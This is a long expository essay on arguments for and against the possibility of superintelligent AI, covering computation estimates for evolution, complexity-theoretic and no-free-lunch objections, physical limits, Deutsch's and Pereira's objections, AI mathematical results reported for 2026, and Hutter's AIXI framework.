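Shulman and Bostrom also estimate how much computation the recipe would take. They start with 10<sup>19</sup> insects, generously give each the 10<sup>5</sup> neurons of a fruit fly, and multiply by ten to cover all other animals. That makes 10<sup>25</sup> neurons alive at any time. Nervous systems have existed for somewhat less than a billion years. Simulating one neuron takes from about one operation per second in very abstract models to about 10<sup>10</sup> in very detailed ones.

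They conclude that a computer would need to perform between 10<sup>31</sup> and 10<sup>44</sup> operations per second to fit all this into one year. The lower figure looks like a mistake, since 10<sup>25</sup> neurons × 10<sup>9</sup> years × one operation per second is 10<sup>34</sup>. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10<sup>16</sup>, and they judge that even another century of Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computing, would not close the gap.

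A year has about 3 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, so even their lower figure means 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> operations in total, and the corrected one means 3 × 10<sup>41</sup>. AI companies rarely publish the size of their largest training runs, but a generous estimate for 2026 is a million chips, each performing 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations per second for a hundred days, which comes to about 10<sup>28</sup> operations. Repeating evolution would take at least ten billion times as many operations, and more than ten trillion times as many with the corrected figure.

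*From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate that the computation used to train leading models grows four- to fivefold each year. At that rate, training runs would reach the lower figure in about 16 years and the corrected one in about 21, but growth can't continue that long on anything like present hardware. At a trillion operations per joule, roughly what current AI chips achieve, 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> operations would use as much energy as humanity now consumes in half a million years.

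Nobody would copy evolution so faithfully. Natural selection isn't directed at intelligence. Much of it goes into things like the arms race between parasites and immune systems, and mutations that have always been lethal keep occurring. Shulman and Bostrom think engineers could reduce the computation by many orders of magnitude by avoiding such waste, but they can't tell whether the reduction would be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Simulating a realistic world for the creatures to live in would take more computation, though a simpler world designed to reward reasoning would probably work better.

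The recipe is therefore out of reach unless the savings are huge, which leaves the argument about difficulty. The best evidence for that argument is now machine learning. Modern training methods calculate how to adjust each of a model's billions of internal numbers to reduce its errors, whereas natural selection works mainly through which animals have offspring. With a tiny fraction of evolution's computation, these methods have produced systems that converse, write software and prove theorems. The systems had a head start because they learned from text written by people whose brains had already evolved, but future engineers will have the same head start.

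### The claim that learning is intractable

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept that human thought is a form of computation, and so that a machine could in principle do it. They deny that anyone can find the right program by machine learning. Their argument belongs to complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require as they get larger. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size. The difference can be enormous. At size 100, a method that takes *n*<sup>3</sup> steps needs a million of them, while one that takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps needs about 10<sup>30</sup>.

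They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution *D* of situations and human responses. Her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program of at most a given length *K* for an algorithm *A* that satisfies

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B<sub>s</sub>*] ≥ |*B<sub>s</sub>*| / |*B*| + ε(*n*).

Here *s* is a situation described in *n* bits, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B<sub>s</sub>* is the set of behaviours a human might show in that situation. If 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, random guessing succeeds 1% of the time, and Ingenia's algorithm only has to do slightly better. The margin ε(*n*) can be small as long as it doesn't shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*. Her probability of producing such an algorithm can also be small, as long as it meets the same condition.

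She also has data without errors or bias, she can use any learning method that anyone will ever invent, and a suitable algorithm is guaranteed to exist. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if the task is intractable even for her, it must be at least as hard for real engineers.

Their proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone provides examples of *n*-bit inputs with yes-or-no labels and promises that one of two things is true: either a short, efficient program predicts the labels perfectly, or no short program predicts them noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to determine which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this is intractable, under standard assumptions. The rest of the proof goes like this:

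1. Suppose that some efficient method *M* solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat its inputs as situations and its labels as behaviours, and give them to *M*.
3. Run *M* many times, test each resulting algorithm on new examples, and keep the best.
4. If the best one clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.
5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, which contradicts Hirahara's result. So *M* can't exist.

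Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which seems human in casual tests but behaves wrongly in exponentially many situations. They also argue that engineers can't get around the problem by training AI on one mental ability at a time, because combining the abilities would then have to be intractable.

### What the proof assumes about the data

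Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, locates the error in step 2. AI-by-Learning was supposed to be about human behaviour, and a method that learns from examples of human behaviour might fail completely on the arbitrary labels of Perfect-vs-Chance. But the proof works only if *M* succeeds on every distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, which is much harder than learning to behave like a person.

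To show that the argument must contain an error, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, yet neural networks learned to do so in 2012. The argument would even apply to telling whether a picture is brighter or darker than medium grey.

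This objection is decisive against the proof as published. Complexity theorists know that a problem can be hard in general but easy in the cases that matter. For example, deciding whether a logical formula can be true is intractable in general, as far as anyone knows, but easy when each clause has at most two terms. Van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases, which would require a mathematical description of it.

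They might point out that people can carry out algorithms, including cryptographic hash functions, which scramble their inputs beyond recovery. Guerzhoy replies that people usually need pen and paper for this, and the task may be much easier for a learner that sees the intermediate steps. If the data leave out something essential, such as a secret key, no learner can predict the result, but neither can another human, so this failure has little to do with intelligence.

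Even a correct proof that machines can't learn to imitate people wouldn't rule out superintelligence, because there are other ways to make machines intelligent. For example, a program can learn chess by playing against itself and become far better than any human without playing like one.

Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human-level AI is achievable. Guerzhoy's reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the original theorem. Van Rooij and Guest still called AI systems decoys in a 2026 article, *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, which Radboud University publicised, citing the theorem in support.

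### If intelligence is intractable, how did evolution find it?

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, asks what the intractability claim would imply about evolution. Such claims usually assume, among other things, that P ≠ NP, which means roughly that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Most experts believe this, but nobody has proved it. Earth is a physical system, and it produced creatures that use language. If producing such creatures is intractable given P ≠ NP, then either P = NP or humans are an exponentially unlikely accident that looks ordinary because of a selection effect.

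The unlikely accident is the same as the one-planet-in-10<sup>1000</sup> scenario. Guerzhoy would sooner doubt that P ≠ NP than believe in it, but evolution's success can be explained without doing either. The general problem can be intractable even if the particular problem that evolution faced was not. Intractability also describes how difficulty grows as problems get larger without limit, and evolution only had to produce brains of a certain size.

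*Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* makes a similar intractability argument about adaptation. Some psychologists think that people and animals rely on a "toolbox" of simple rules of thumb that suit their environment. The paper proves that fitting such a toolbox to an environment is intractable in general, and remains intractable even if the toolbox evolves along with the environment. But crows and octopuses evidently behave in ways that suit their environments. If they depend on such toolboxes, the environments on Earth must be easier to adapt to than the worst case.

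### No free lunch

Sceptics sometimes appeal to a more general result, the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved for learning in 1996. For example, suppose each object has three yes-or-no features, so there are eight kinds of object, and each kind has a yes-or-no label. A learner has seen the labels of six kinds and must predict the other two. Those two can have four combinations of labels. Whatever the learner predicts, it will get both right in one case, one right in two cases, and neither right in the remaining case. If all four combinations are equally likely, every learner scores 50% on average, including one that guesses at random.

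The theorem extends this to problems of any size, and *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists a counterpart for optimisation, the search for the best of many options. These results do not by themselves show that general intelligence is impossible. Grigoryan (2026), in *Computational irreducibility and the limits of optimization*, warns against confusing the claim that no algorithm is best for every problem with the claim that no better algorithm exists for a particular problem.

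The theorem's average gives equal weight to every possible labelling, and almost all labellings are noise. With 20 features instead of three, there are about a million kinds of object and 2<sup>1,048,576</sup> ways to label them. There are fewer than 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> programs shorter than a million bits, so at most one labelling in 2<sup>48,576</sup> has a program that short. For nearly all labellings, the shortest program is about as long as the full list of labels.

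The real world has regularities. Objects that look alike tend to behave alike, and the laws of physics stay the same from day to day. A learner that expects such regularities will do better here than one that doesn't, although it would do worse in a world without them. Guerzhoy gives the example of convolutional networks, which look for the same patterns in every part of an image, so they suit photographs. Hutter's AIXI likewise favours simple explanations, although even computable versions of it need a great deal of computation.

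Regularity alone doesn't make a problem easy for every learner. *The subset parity learning problem* describes a problem that is hard for neural networks trained in the usual way. Someone secretly chooses some of *n* switches, and a lamp lights up whenever an odd number of the chosen switches are on. The rule is very short, but when *n* is large, such a network has almost no chance of learning it in a feasible time. Yet a student who knows some algebra can treat each example as an equation and solve for the chosen switches after seeing only slightly more than *n* examples.

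Hirahara, whose theorem van Rooij and colleagues used, has since worked on which problems learners can handle. Hirahara and Nanashima use a kind of compression to give an exact condition for when an efficient algorithm can predict a sequence, and their result doesn't depend on any unproven assumption. Nobody knows how to apply such a condition to the whole of human experience, but this sort of result could settle whether learning is feasible.

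*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) proves a related theorem about generality. If an agent has to perform well on every possible mixture of tasks, its guaranteed score is its score on its worst task, because one of the mixtures consists entirely of that task. A machine that scored 99% on a thousand tasks and zero on one would have a guaranteed score of zero, and so would most people if the tasks included a hard enough one. This is a good reason to specify which tasks count, as Bostrom's definition does with "domains of interest".

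### Recognising a superintelligence

Another kind of impossibility result concerns proving that a given machine is superintelligent. Rice's theorem, from 1953, implies that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all such functions have the property or none do. Suppose that a perfect tester could determine whether any program was superintelligent. Given a superintelligent program *S* and any other program *P*, one could write a new program that first runs *P* and then, if *P* finishes, behaves exactly like *S*. The new program would be superintelligent only if *P* finishes, so the tester could be used to determine whether any program finishes, which Turing proved that no program can do.

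The argument assumes that a superintelligent program *S* exists, so it can't show that such programs are impossible. If they were impossible, a perfect tester would be easy to write, because it could always output "no".

*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* argues that even the tester may be possible. Rice's theorem applies to traits that depend only on a program's inputs and outputs. Other traits depend on how the program works, including how long it takes, and some of these are decidable. Suppose that a superintelligence has to answer each question within an hour on a particular computer. Then *P* matters only if it finishes within the hour, which one can check by running it for an hour.

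People can also prove things about particular programs despite Rice's theorem, as programmers do when they verify that code sorts a list correctly. And building an intelligent machine doesn't require a proof that it is intelligent, since evolution produced brains without any such proof. Guerzhoy expects that if anyone builds a system with human-level language, they will demonstrate it before anyone formally proves that it is human-level.

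### What each result rules out

| Result | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Observation selection effect | Inferring that intelligence evolves easily just because humans exist, unless one accepts the Self-Indication Assumption |
| Convergent evolution | The need for great luck between simple nervous systems and tool use, unless the shared ancestor already had some hidden advantage |
| Carter's model of hard steps | Hundreds of extremely improbable steps on the way to human intelligence, if the model is right |
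| Shulman and Bostrom's estimate | Simulating the whole evolution of nervous systems on the computers of 2026 |
| van Rooij and colleagues' theorem | An efficient method that can learn from every distribution for which a good short program exists, under standard assumptions |
| No free lunch | A learner that beats all others on average when every conceivable problem counts equally |
| Rice's theorem | A program that can always tell from the function another program computes whether it is superintelligent, if any such program exists |

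## Whether there is room above the human level

Even if people can build a machine with human-level intelligence, whether by copying a brain, training a learner or some other route, superintelligence requires two more steps. The first is to a machine somewhat more intelligent than the best human, and the second is to one far more intelligent. Chalmers defends these steps separately, as the extension premise and the amplification premise.

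The extension premise relies on the idea of an extendible method, which is one that people can easily improve so that it yields more intelligent systems:

1. If people create human-level AI, they will do it by an extendible method.
2. If they use an extendible method, they will soon be able to extend it.
3. Extending it will yield AI more intelligent than any human.

Chalmers thinks the last two steps follow from the definition, so only the first is in doubt. But the third doesn't quite follow, because an easy improvement might make a machine of average human intelligence only slightly better. The method has to work across the whole range of human intelligence. That range is probably narrow, because Einstein's brain had much the same size and design as everyone else's.

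Whole brain emulation is an awkward case for step 1, because making a working copy of a brain more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent. Chalmers concedes this, but expects emulation to lead to methods that people can extend. Engineers could run the copy faster, run many copies together, or alter one and see what happens. If the change did harm, they could restore the saved version, which isn't possible with a biological brain.

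It seems unlikely that humans are at the peak of possible intelligence, or that people can create nothing more intelligent than themselves. The human brain had to fit through a pelvis at birth and run on about 20 watts from food, and engineers have neither constraint. Programmers have also been losing to their own chess programs for decades, so people can build something that surpasses them in at least one domain.

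### How gains could lead to further gains

The amplification premise is that a machine above the human level would lead to superintelligence. In Chalmers's version, the first such machine exceeds its creator's intelligence by some amount δ. It can therefore design a successor that exceeds it by at least δ, the successor can do the same, and enough such steps add up to superintelligence. This argument depends on the proportionality thesis, that more intelligent designers are proportionately better at designing intelligence.

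The number of generations needed depends heavily on how the gains change from one generation to the next. Suppose the target is 100 times the human level and the first gain is 10%.

| Gains in later generations | Generations needed to reach 100 times the human level |
|---|---|
| 10% each time | 49 |
| The same absolute amount each time (a tenth of the human level) | 990 |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on (10% divided by the generation number) | About 10<sup>20</sup> |
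| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on (halving) | Never; the total gain stays below 22% |

In the third case, intelligence has no upper limit, yet nobody would ever see a superintelligence. An opponent of the amplification premise therefore doesn't have to show that intelligence has an upper limit.

Chalmers points out that if the argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for some rescaled version, such as a logarithmic one. Steady 10% gains on the original scale become equal additions on a logarithmic scale, so each is a smaller percentage gain than the last. The argument is interesting only if high values on the chosen measure correspond to intelligence that people would recognise as far beyond human.

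Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. He replies that small differences in ability can make large differences to what people design. Alan Turing was not so different from an average person, he argues, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. This example shows that a little extra ability can matter a great deal at one moment in history, but not that the next improvement will be as easy to find as the last one, as the thesis requires.

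In his reply to critics, Chalmers repeats a parody of Good's argument that came from a teacher in one of his audiences. A superteacher would be someone who teaches better than every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this to happen. Pupils' brains have limited capacity, and being taught by someone 10% better doesn't make a person 10% better at teaching. The parody doesn't refute Good's argument, because AI designers can at least change the capacity of the system they are improving, but it shows that the argument's form alone doesn't make it valid.

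Humans may also be below the level where exponential self-improvement starts. In *Self-improving AI* (2007), the computer scientist John Storrs Hall wonders whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 would just get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 would improve itself exponentially. If there is such a threshold, some humans may already be above it, and an AI would need to match them, rather than the average human, for the process to start.

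### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, in roughly the way humans are smarter than other animals.

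The usual argument from hardware supports the first form. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs at two billion cycles a second, ten million times as many. Signals travel along nerve fibres at up to 120 metres a second, so they take at least 1.25 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres wide. Light travels about 375 kilometres in that time, so a machine could be far larger than a brain without its parts taking longer to communicate.

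An emulated person would not necessarily think ten million times as fast, because a processor needs an enormous number of cycles to update billions of neurons and their connections, unless each neuron has its own circuit. Dividing the machine's total computing power by the brain's gives a better estimate. Hutter cites 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second for a brain, and the largest supercomputers perform somewhat more than 10<sup>18</sup>. If that figure for the brain is right and the software is efficient, an emulation could run a hundred to a thousand times as fast as a brain. Hall calculates that at a thousand times human speed, a machine could complete a college course in ten minutes and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks.

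Hardware also supports the collective form, because anyone who can run one program can run a thousand copies by buying more machines, whereas training another scientist takes more than twenty years. Neither fact is evidence for or against the quality form.

### What physics allows

Computing power could still have a physical limit close to what brains already achieve. Two well-known limits show that it doesn't.

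The first is Landauer's limit on energy. Erasing one bit of information at temperature *T* releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules, so a device that uses 20 watts, like a brain, can erase at most

20 / (2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup>) ≈ 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits per second.

That is roughly a million times Hutter's figure for the brain, but bit erasures and operations are different units. If each operation erases a thousand bits, the limit is 7 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, which is 700 to 7,000 times Hutter's figure. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in principle do better.

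Present chips are far from this. They perform about a trillion operations per joule, or 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second on 20 watts, so brains are still 50 to 500 times as efficient. But a machine can use more than 20 watts. With present chips, matching the higher estimate for a brain takes about 10 kilowatts, and a large data centre uses thousands of times as much.

The second limit comes from quantum mechanics, and the physicist Seth Lloyd applied it to computers in 2000. A system with energy *E* can pass through at most 2*E*/πħ distinguishable states per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. For one kilogram of matter, with all its mass counted as energy through *E* = *mc*<sup>2</sup>, the limit is about 5 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations per second. Nobody could build this computer as Lloyd describes it, because it would be a ball of plasma at around a billion degrees.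 His figure limits what is physically possible, but Landauer's limit is a much better guide to what technology could achieve.

### Why spare computation is not spare intelligence

Some problems get harder so quickly that extra computation hardly helps. Suppose a machine has to find the right setting of *n* on-off switches by trying every combination. Each additional switch doubles the work, so a million times as much computing power lets it handle only 20 more switches. Going from a brain's 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second to Lloyd's limit would add about 115 switches.

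A better method can help far more than this. In the parity problem with the switches and the lamp, a laptop can use a little algebra to find the answer for thousands of switches. The hardware argument shows that a machine could have much more computation than a brain, but not whether there are better methods of thinking for it to use. Hutter's work addresses a related question, whether intelligence itself has an upper bound.

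The archaeological record also doesn't suggest that more neurons reliably produce more invention. Hall notes that Neanderthals had brains about 10% larger than ours, yet their technology stayed nearly constant for 100,000 years. The record is thin, though, and Hall's reading of it is open to dispute.

### Deutsch's objection

David Deutsch, whose principle about simulating physical systems came up earlier, denies that a quality superintelligence is possible at all. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers". In simplified form:

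1. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory.
2. People have a similar universality about explanations. Whatever anyone can explain, people can come to understand.
3. So no machine could have an explanation that is permanently beyond people.
4. So machines could surpass people only in speed and memory, and people could use technology to gain those advantages too.

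On this view, Chalmers's comparison with mice is wrong. A mouse can't understand physics however long it has, because it can't create explanations. Humans can, and there is no further threshold above that ability.

Step 1 is true but doesn't support step 2, which needs its own evidence. A person with a pencil and unlimited time could carry out every instruction in a superintelligent program, and would then produce brilliant answers without understanding them, like the person in Searle's Chinese room.

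Hall reviews evidence on a related question, whether there is a level of learning ability from which a mind can improve itself without limit, and whether humans have reached it. Chimpanzees learn, but they will never create a chimpanzee-level AI. Individual humans learn rapidly in childhood and then largely settle down. Hall finds science the most compelling evidence that humans have reached this level, because it has no obvious upper limit and has repeatedly replaced intuitions that people were born with, such as a fixed up and down. Hall still suspects that the average individual may fall just short.

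Even if Deutsch is right that other minds could surpass ours "only in speed and memory", those differences could be very large. Chalmers's imagined being that matches the Manhattan Project in one second differs from people only in speed. A difference in speed can also come from a difference in method. Someone who tries every setting of 100 switches and someone who uses algebra will both find the answer eventually, but the first needs about 10<sup>30</sup> trials. Deutsch can reply that the first person could learn algebra, but that is possible only once somebody has discovered it. A mind that regularly made such discoveries centuries before anyone else would be superintelligent by most people's standards.

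On his view, an early ceiling on intelligence would also be very surprising, because if there is no limit to what people can explain, there is none for machines that can do whatever people can.

### The anthropic argument

Pereira (2017) raises a different objection in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, which tries to infer the absence of superintelligence from the fact that the reader is human. The argument relies on the Self-Sampling Assumption, which treats the reader as a random observer.

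Pereira first has to deal with animals. They vastly outnumber humans, so if many of them are conscious, a random observer would almost certainly not be human. His solution is to count larger minds for more. You should reason as if your present experience were a random sample from all the conscious experience that ever exists, weighted by the size of the mind that has it. The argument is then:

1. If people create one superintelligence, many will follow.
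2. If there are many, their minds will make up most of the conscious experience that ever exists.
3. A random sample of experience would then probably belong to a superintelligence, and yours belongs to a human. So superintelligences probably don't make up most of it.
4. So people will probably not create superintelligence.

The effect can be very large. Suppose you initially think a future full of superintelligences is 50% likely, and that they would have 999 of every 1,000 units of experience in it. You are then about a thousand times as likely to be human if that future never comes, so finding that you are human lowers its probability from 50% to about 0.1%.

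Pereira answers two objections. The first is that superintelligences might use their computing power to simulate huge numbers of human-like minds, which would make human experience common again. He replies that a simulation can't contain more computation than the machine that runs it. The second is Searle's claim that digital computers can't be conscious. Pereira rejects it and adds that people might build a conscious superintelligence from something more like biological tissue.

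One of the bigger problems is that the answer depends on a disputed rule for reasoning about one's own existence. If one instead applies the Self-Indication Assumption to experience, the future with superintelligences gets a thousand times more weight because it contains a thousand times as much experience, which exactly cancels the reduction. That assumption has strange consequences of its own, but both rules are respectable, and the argument is weak because it works under only one of them.

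The weighting may not make humans typical even today. Shulman and Bostrom's figures imply 10<sup>24</sup> insect neurons, more than a thousand times the roughly 7 × 10<sup>20</sup> neurons of eight billion humans. If insects are conscious in proportion to their neurons, Pereira's rule implies that you are probably an insect. He could reply that insects aren't conscious, or that consciousness grows much faster than the number of neurons. He admits that whether human experience is extensive enough is an open question.

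In any case, the argument is about the forecast and doesn't address whether superintelligence is technologically possible. Pereira says it identifies no particular obstacle, and that humanity might simply destroy itself first. The argument also doesn't apply to superintelligences that aren't conscious, which would still count under Chalmers's behavioural definition.

### Mathematics in 2026

The arguments so far do little to show whether any machine has surpassed the best humans at something intellectually serious. Chess programs have, but chess is a narrow game with fixed rules. Research mathematics is a better test, because the best human minds have tried and failed to solve its open problems.

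In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, Binder (2026) ranked open problems by how often mathematicians mention them in paper titles and abstracts. In the six months to December 2026, AI systems, sometimes working with people, resolved 32 of the top 100, more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a whole year was four. Historically, people solved about 1% of the open problems in the top 300 each year. Since May, the rate has been roughly 40 to 100 times as high, depending on the rank of the problems. Explicit counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade, so the AI systems weren't just searching for counterexamples.

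The most famous result is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it in November with the company's Claude models. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians then confirmed the steps with several proof-checkers.

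Three days later Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, settling a question that had been open since the late 1970s. *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026) presents it as a warm-up for the question of whether P = NP. The result concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. Both add up the same products, except that half of the products in a determinant have a minus sign. Computers calculate determinants quickly. The theorem implies that no formula-like procedure can calculate permanents with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only as a fixed power of the table's size. This limit applies to every future machine that works this way, including a superintelligent one.

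These results make it hard to believe that human ability is a ceiling in mathematics. It is less clear which of Bostrom's three forms the machines resemble. For nine problems with usable data, Binder estimates that a successful solution took 2.7 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations on average and cost about $110. By Hutter's figure, a brain performs that many operations in between 45 minutes and seven and a half hours. Binder's rough minimum for a human solution is the work behind one paper, about 0.37 years of full-time research. That would take a brain between 100 and 1,000 times as many operations as the models used. The comparison leaves out training and failed attempts, and an operation in a chip may not be equivalent to one in a brain, but it suggests that the models were doing something more efficient than thinking like a mathematician at high speed.

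On the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, the machines' advantage may instead have been mostly their speed and number. Binder's estimate for solving it is 6.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, equivalent to a brain running without a break for two to 21 years. That is in the same range as the seven years Andrew Wiles spent on Fermat's last theorem.

There is also plenty of room above the level of today's machines. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to a model for a release in October. The model produced results on 372 and nothing publishable on the rest, which were more than 90% of the problems. Of the results, 63% were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases.

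The Riemann proof is also a test of Deutsch's argument. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would finish it in about 590 days, so it is short enough to read in a lifetime. It will support him if people can extract an explanation that they can follow, but his second premise will look doubtful if, after a few decades of effort, they know only that every step is valid.

### Humanity's First Exam

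The same models still make mistakes that look absurd. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 of them on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. To pass a family, a model has to answer each variant correctly on all four tries, for 16 correct answers out of 16.

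On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly but passed only 86% of the families on average. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 92%, and Claude Fable 5.2, from the same series as the model behind the Riemann proof, passed 74%. All five solved every family at least once in 16 tries, so the main problem was reliability.

This doesn't show that people are more reliable. Individual human raters, working with pen and paper, got 90.8% on the original question in each family, which is below the single-try scores of the top twelve models. The selection of questions also favoured the humans, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed and at least three out of four raters had solved. They never asked people to answer all the variants four times. If human errors were independent, a person who is right 90.8% of the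 time would give 16 correct answers in a row only about 21% of the time. Human errors probably aren't independent, so the real figure would be higher, but nobody knows by how much.

The exam does show that the models have different strengths and weaknesses from people. Among the broad categories of candidate questions, humans did worst on mathematical and algorithmic tasks and best on vision, while the models did the reverse. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers.

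Kelly and colleagues also varied how long the models could reason before answering, a small experiment on whether more computation means more intelligence. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high effort, the share of mathematical and algorithmic families it passed rose from 55% to 98%, but the share of vision families rose only from 67% to 70%. Extra reasoning evidently helps when a model can use it to correct its own mistakes, and helps much less when the model has misread the image.

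### From some domains to all

Under Good's definition, a machine that miscounts coffee mugs more often than people do isn't ultraintelligent, no matter what theorems it has proved. Bostrom's definition is less strict because it covers only "virtually all domains of interest", but weak vision affects many domains, including surgery and most manual trades. A machine that excels only at mathematics therefore meets neither definition.

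How much we can infer about other domains from the machines' skill at mathematics depends partly on how they acquired it. The models that solved mathematical problems in 2026 are general, unlike chess programs. Binder observes that companies pay to train them mostly because they are useful for coding and other valuable work, and that their skill at mathematics is largely a side effect. This is some evidence that abilities rise together in machines of this kind, which supports Chalmers's assumption that a self-amplifying capacity will bring others with it.

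Mathematics does have an unusual advantage, because a proof-checker can check an argument within minutes or hours. A machine can therefore make a huge number of attempts and keep the ones that pass. A diplomat may wait ten years to find out whether a treaty was a good idea, and even then the evidence is ambiguous. Superhuman results in mathematics are therefore better evidence about programming, where tests are also quick, than about diplomacy. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he had no doubt that people who understood the new ideas would find some.

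Programming is an especially important domain because it is one of Chalmers's main candidates for the self-amplifying capacity. A machine that is superhuman at programming but poor at vision might still design another machine that sees well. Chalmers similarly says that the self-amplifying capacity need only correlate with the ability to create systems that have the other capacities. Whether AI that helps with AI research can already create such systems fast enough to matter depends on bottlenecks.

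So far, vision looks like an ordinary engineering problem. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 31% of the vision families in Kelly and colleagues' exam, and Fable 5.2 passed 62%.

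## Hutter's ideal agent: AIXI and the measure of universal intelligence

An exam ranks models only on the tasks its designers chose. Hutter and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, wanted a scale that covers every task and runs from the simplest learning program to the best agent anyone could define. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers, condensed them into the phrase "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and expressed each part of it mathematically.

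AIXI, the agent at the top of the scale, is older than the scale. Hutter described it in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, as a combination of two existing theories. One is about how to predict data when its source is unknown, and the other is about how to act when the source is known.

### Agents, environments and rewards

In each cycle of interaction, the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent can use everything that has happened so far to choose its next action.

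Legg and Hutter give the example of a game with two coins. The agent guesses how many heads will come up, and gets a dollar if it is right. With fair coins it should always guess one, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

The reward defines the task. An agent that gets 1 for winning a game of chess and 0 otherwise has to learn chess, and with different rewards it would have to learn something else. Treating intelligence as reward maximisation lets one framework cover almost any task, though Goertzel objects to this approach.

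Someone still has to decide how much later rewards count. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle, while another explores for 80 cycles, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 in every cycle. The second agent's total reward overtakes the first's only after 640 cycles. The simplest version of AIXI has a fixed lifetime of *m* cycles and counts all rewards within it equally.

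### Kolmogorov complexity

The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, and many environments will fit whatever it has seen. An intelligence test might ask what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, but the polynomial 2*k*<sup>4</sup> − 20*k*<sup>3</sup> + 70*k*<sup>2</sup> − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four numbers, and its next value is 58. People answer 10 because the rule is simpler. Kolmogorov complexity gives "simpler" an exact meaning:

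*K*(*x*) = min {ℓ(*p*) : *U*(*p*) = *x*}

Here *x* is a string of bits, *p* is a program, ℓ(*p*) is the program's length in bits, and *U*, called the reference machine, is a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print it in a loop. The results of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a trillion bits.

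A string can have a shorter program on one reference machine than on another, just as some tasks take fewer lines in one programming language than in another. The invariance theorem limits this difference. If an interpreter for machine *U* takes *c* bits on machine *U*′, switching from *U* to *U*′ raises the complexity of any string by at most *c* bits.

No program can compute *K*. If one could, a short program, say ten thousand bits long, could go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity above a million bits. But that string would then have a complexity of at most ten thousand bits, which is a contradiction.

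### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a method of prediction that keeps every program consistent with the data and gives shorter ones more weight. The weight of a string *x* is

*M*(*x*) = Σ<sub>*p* : *U*(*p*) = *x*∗</sub> 2<sup>−ℓ(*p*)</sup>

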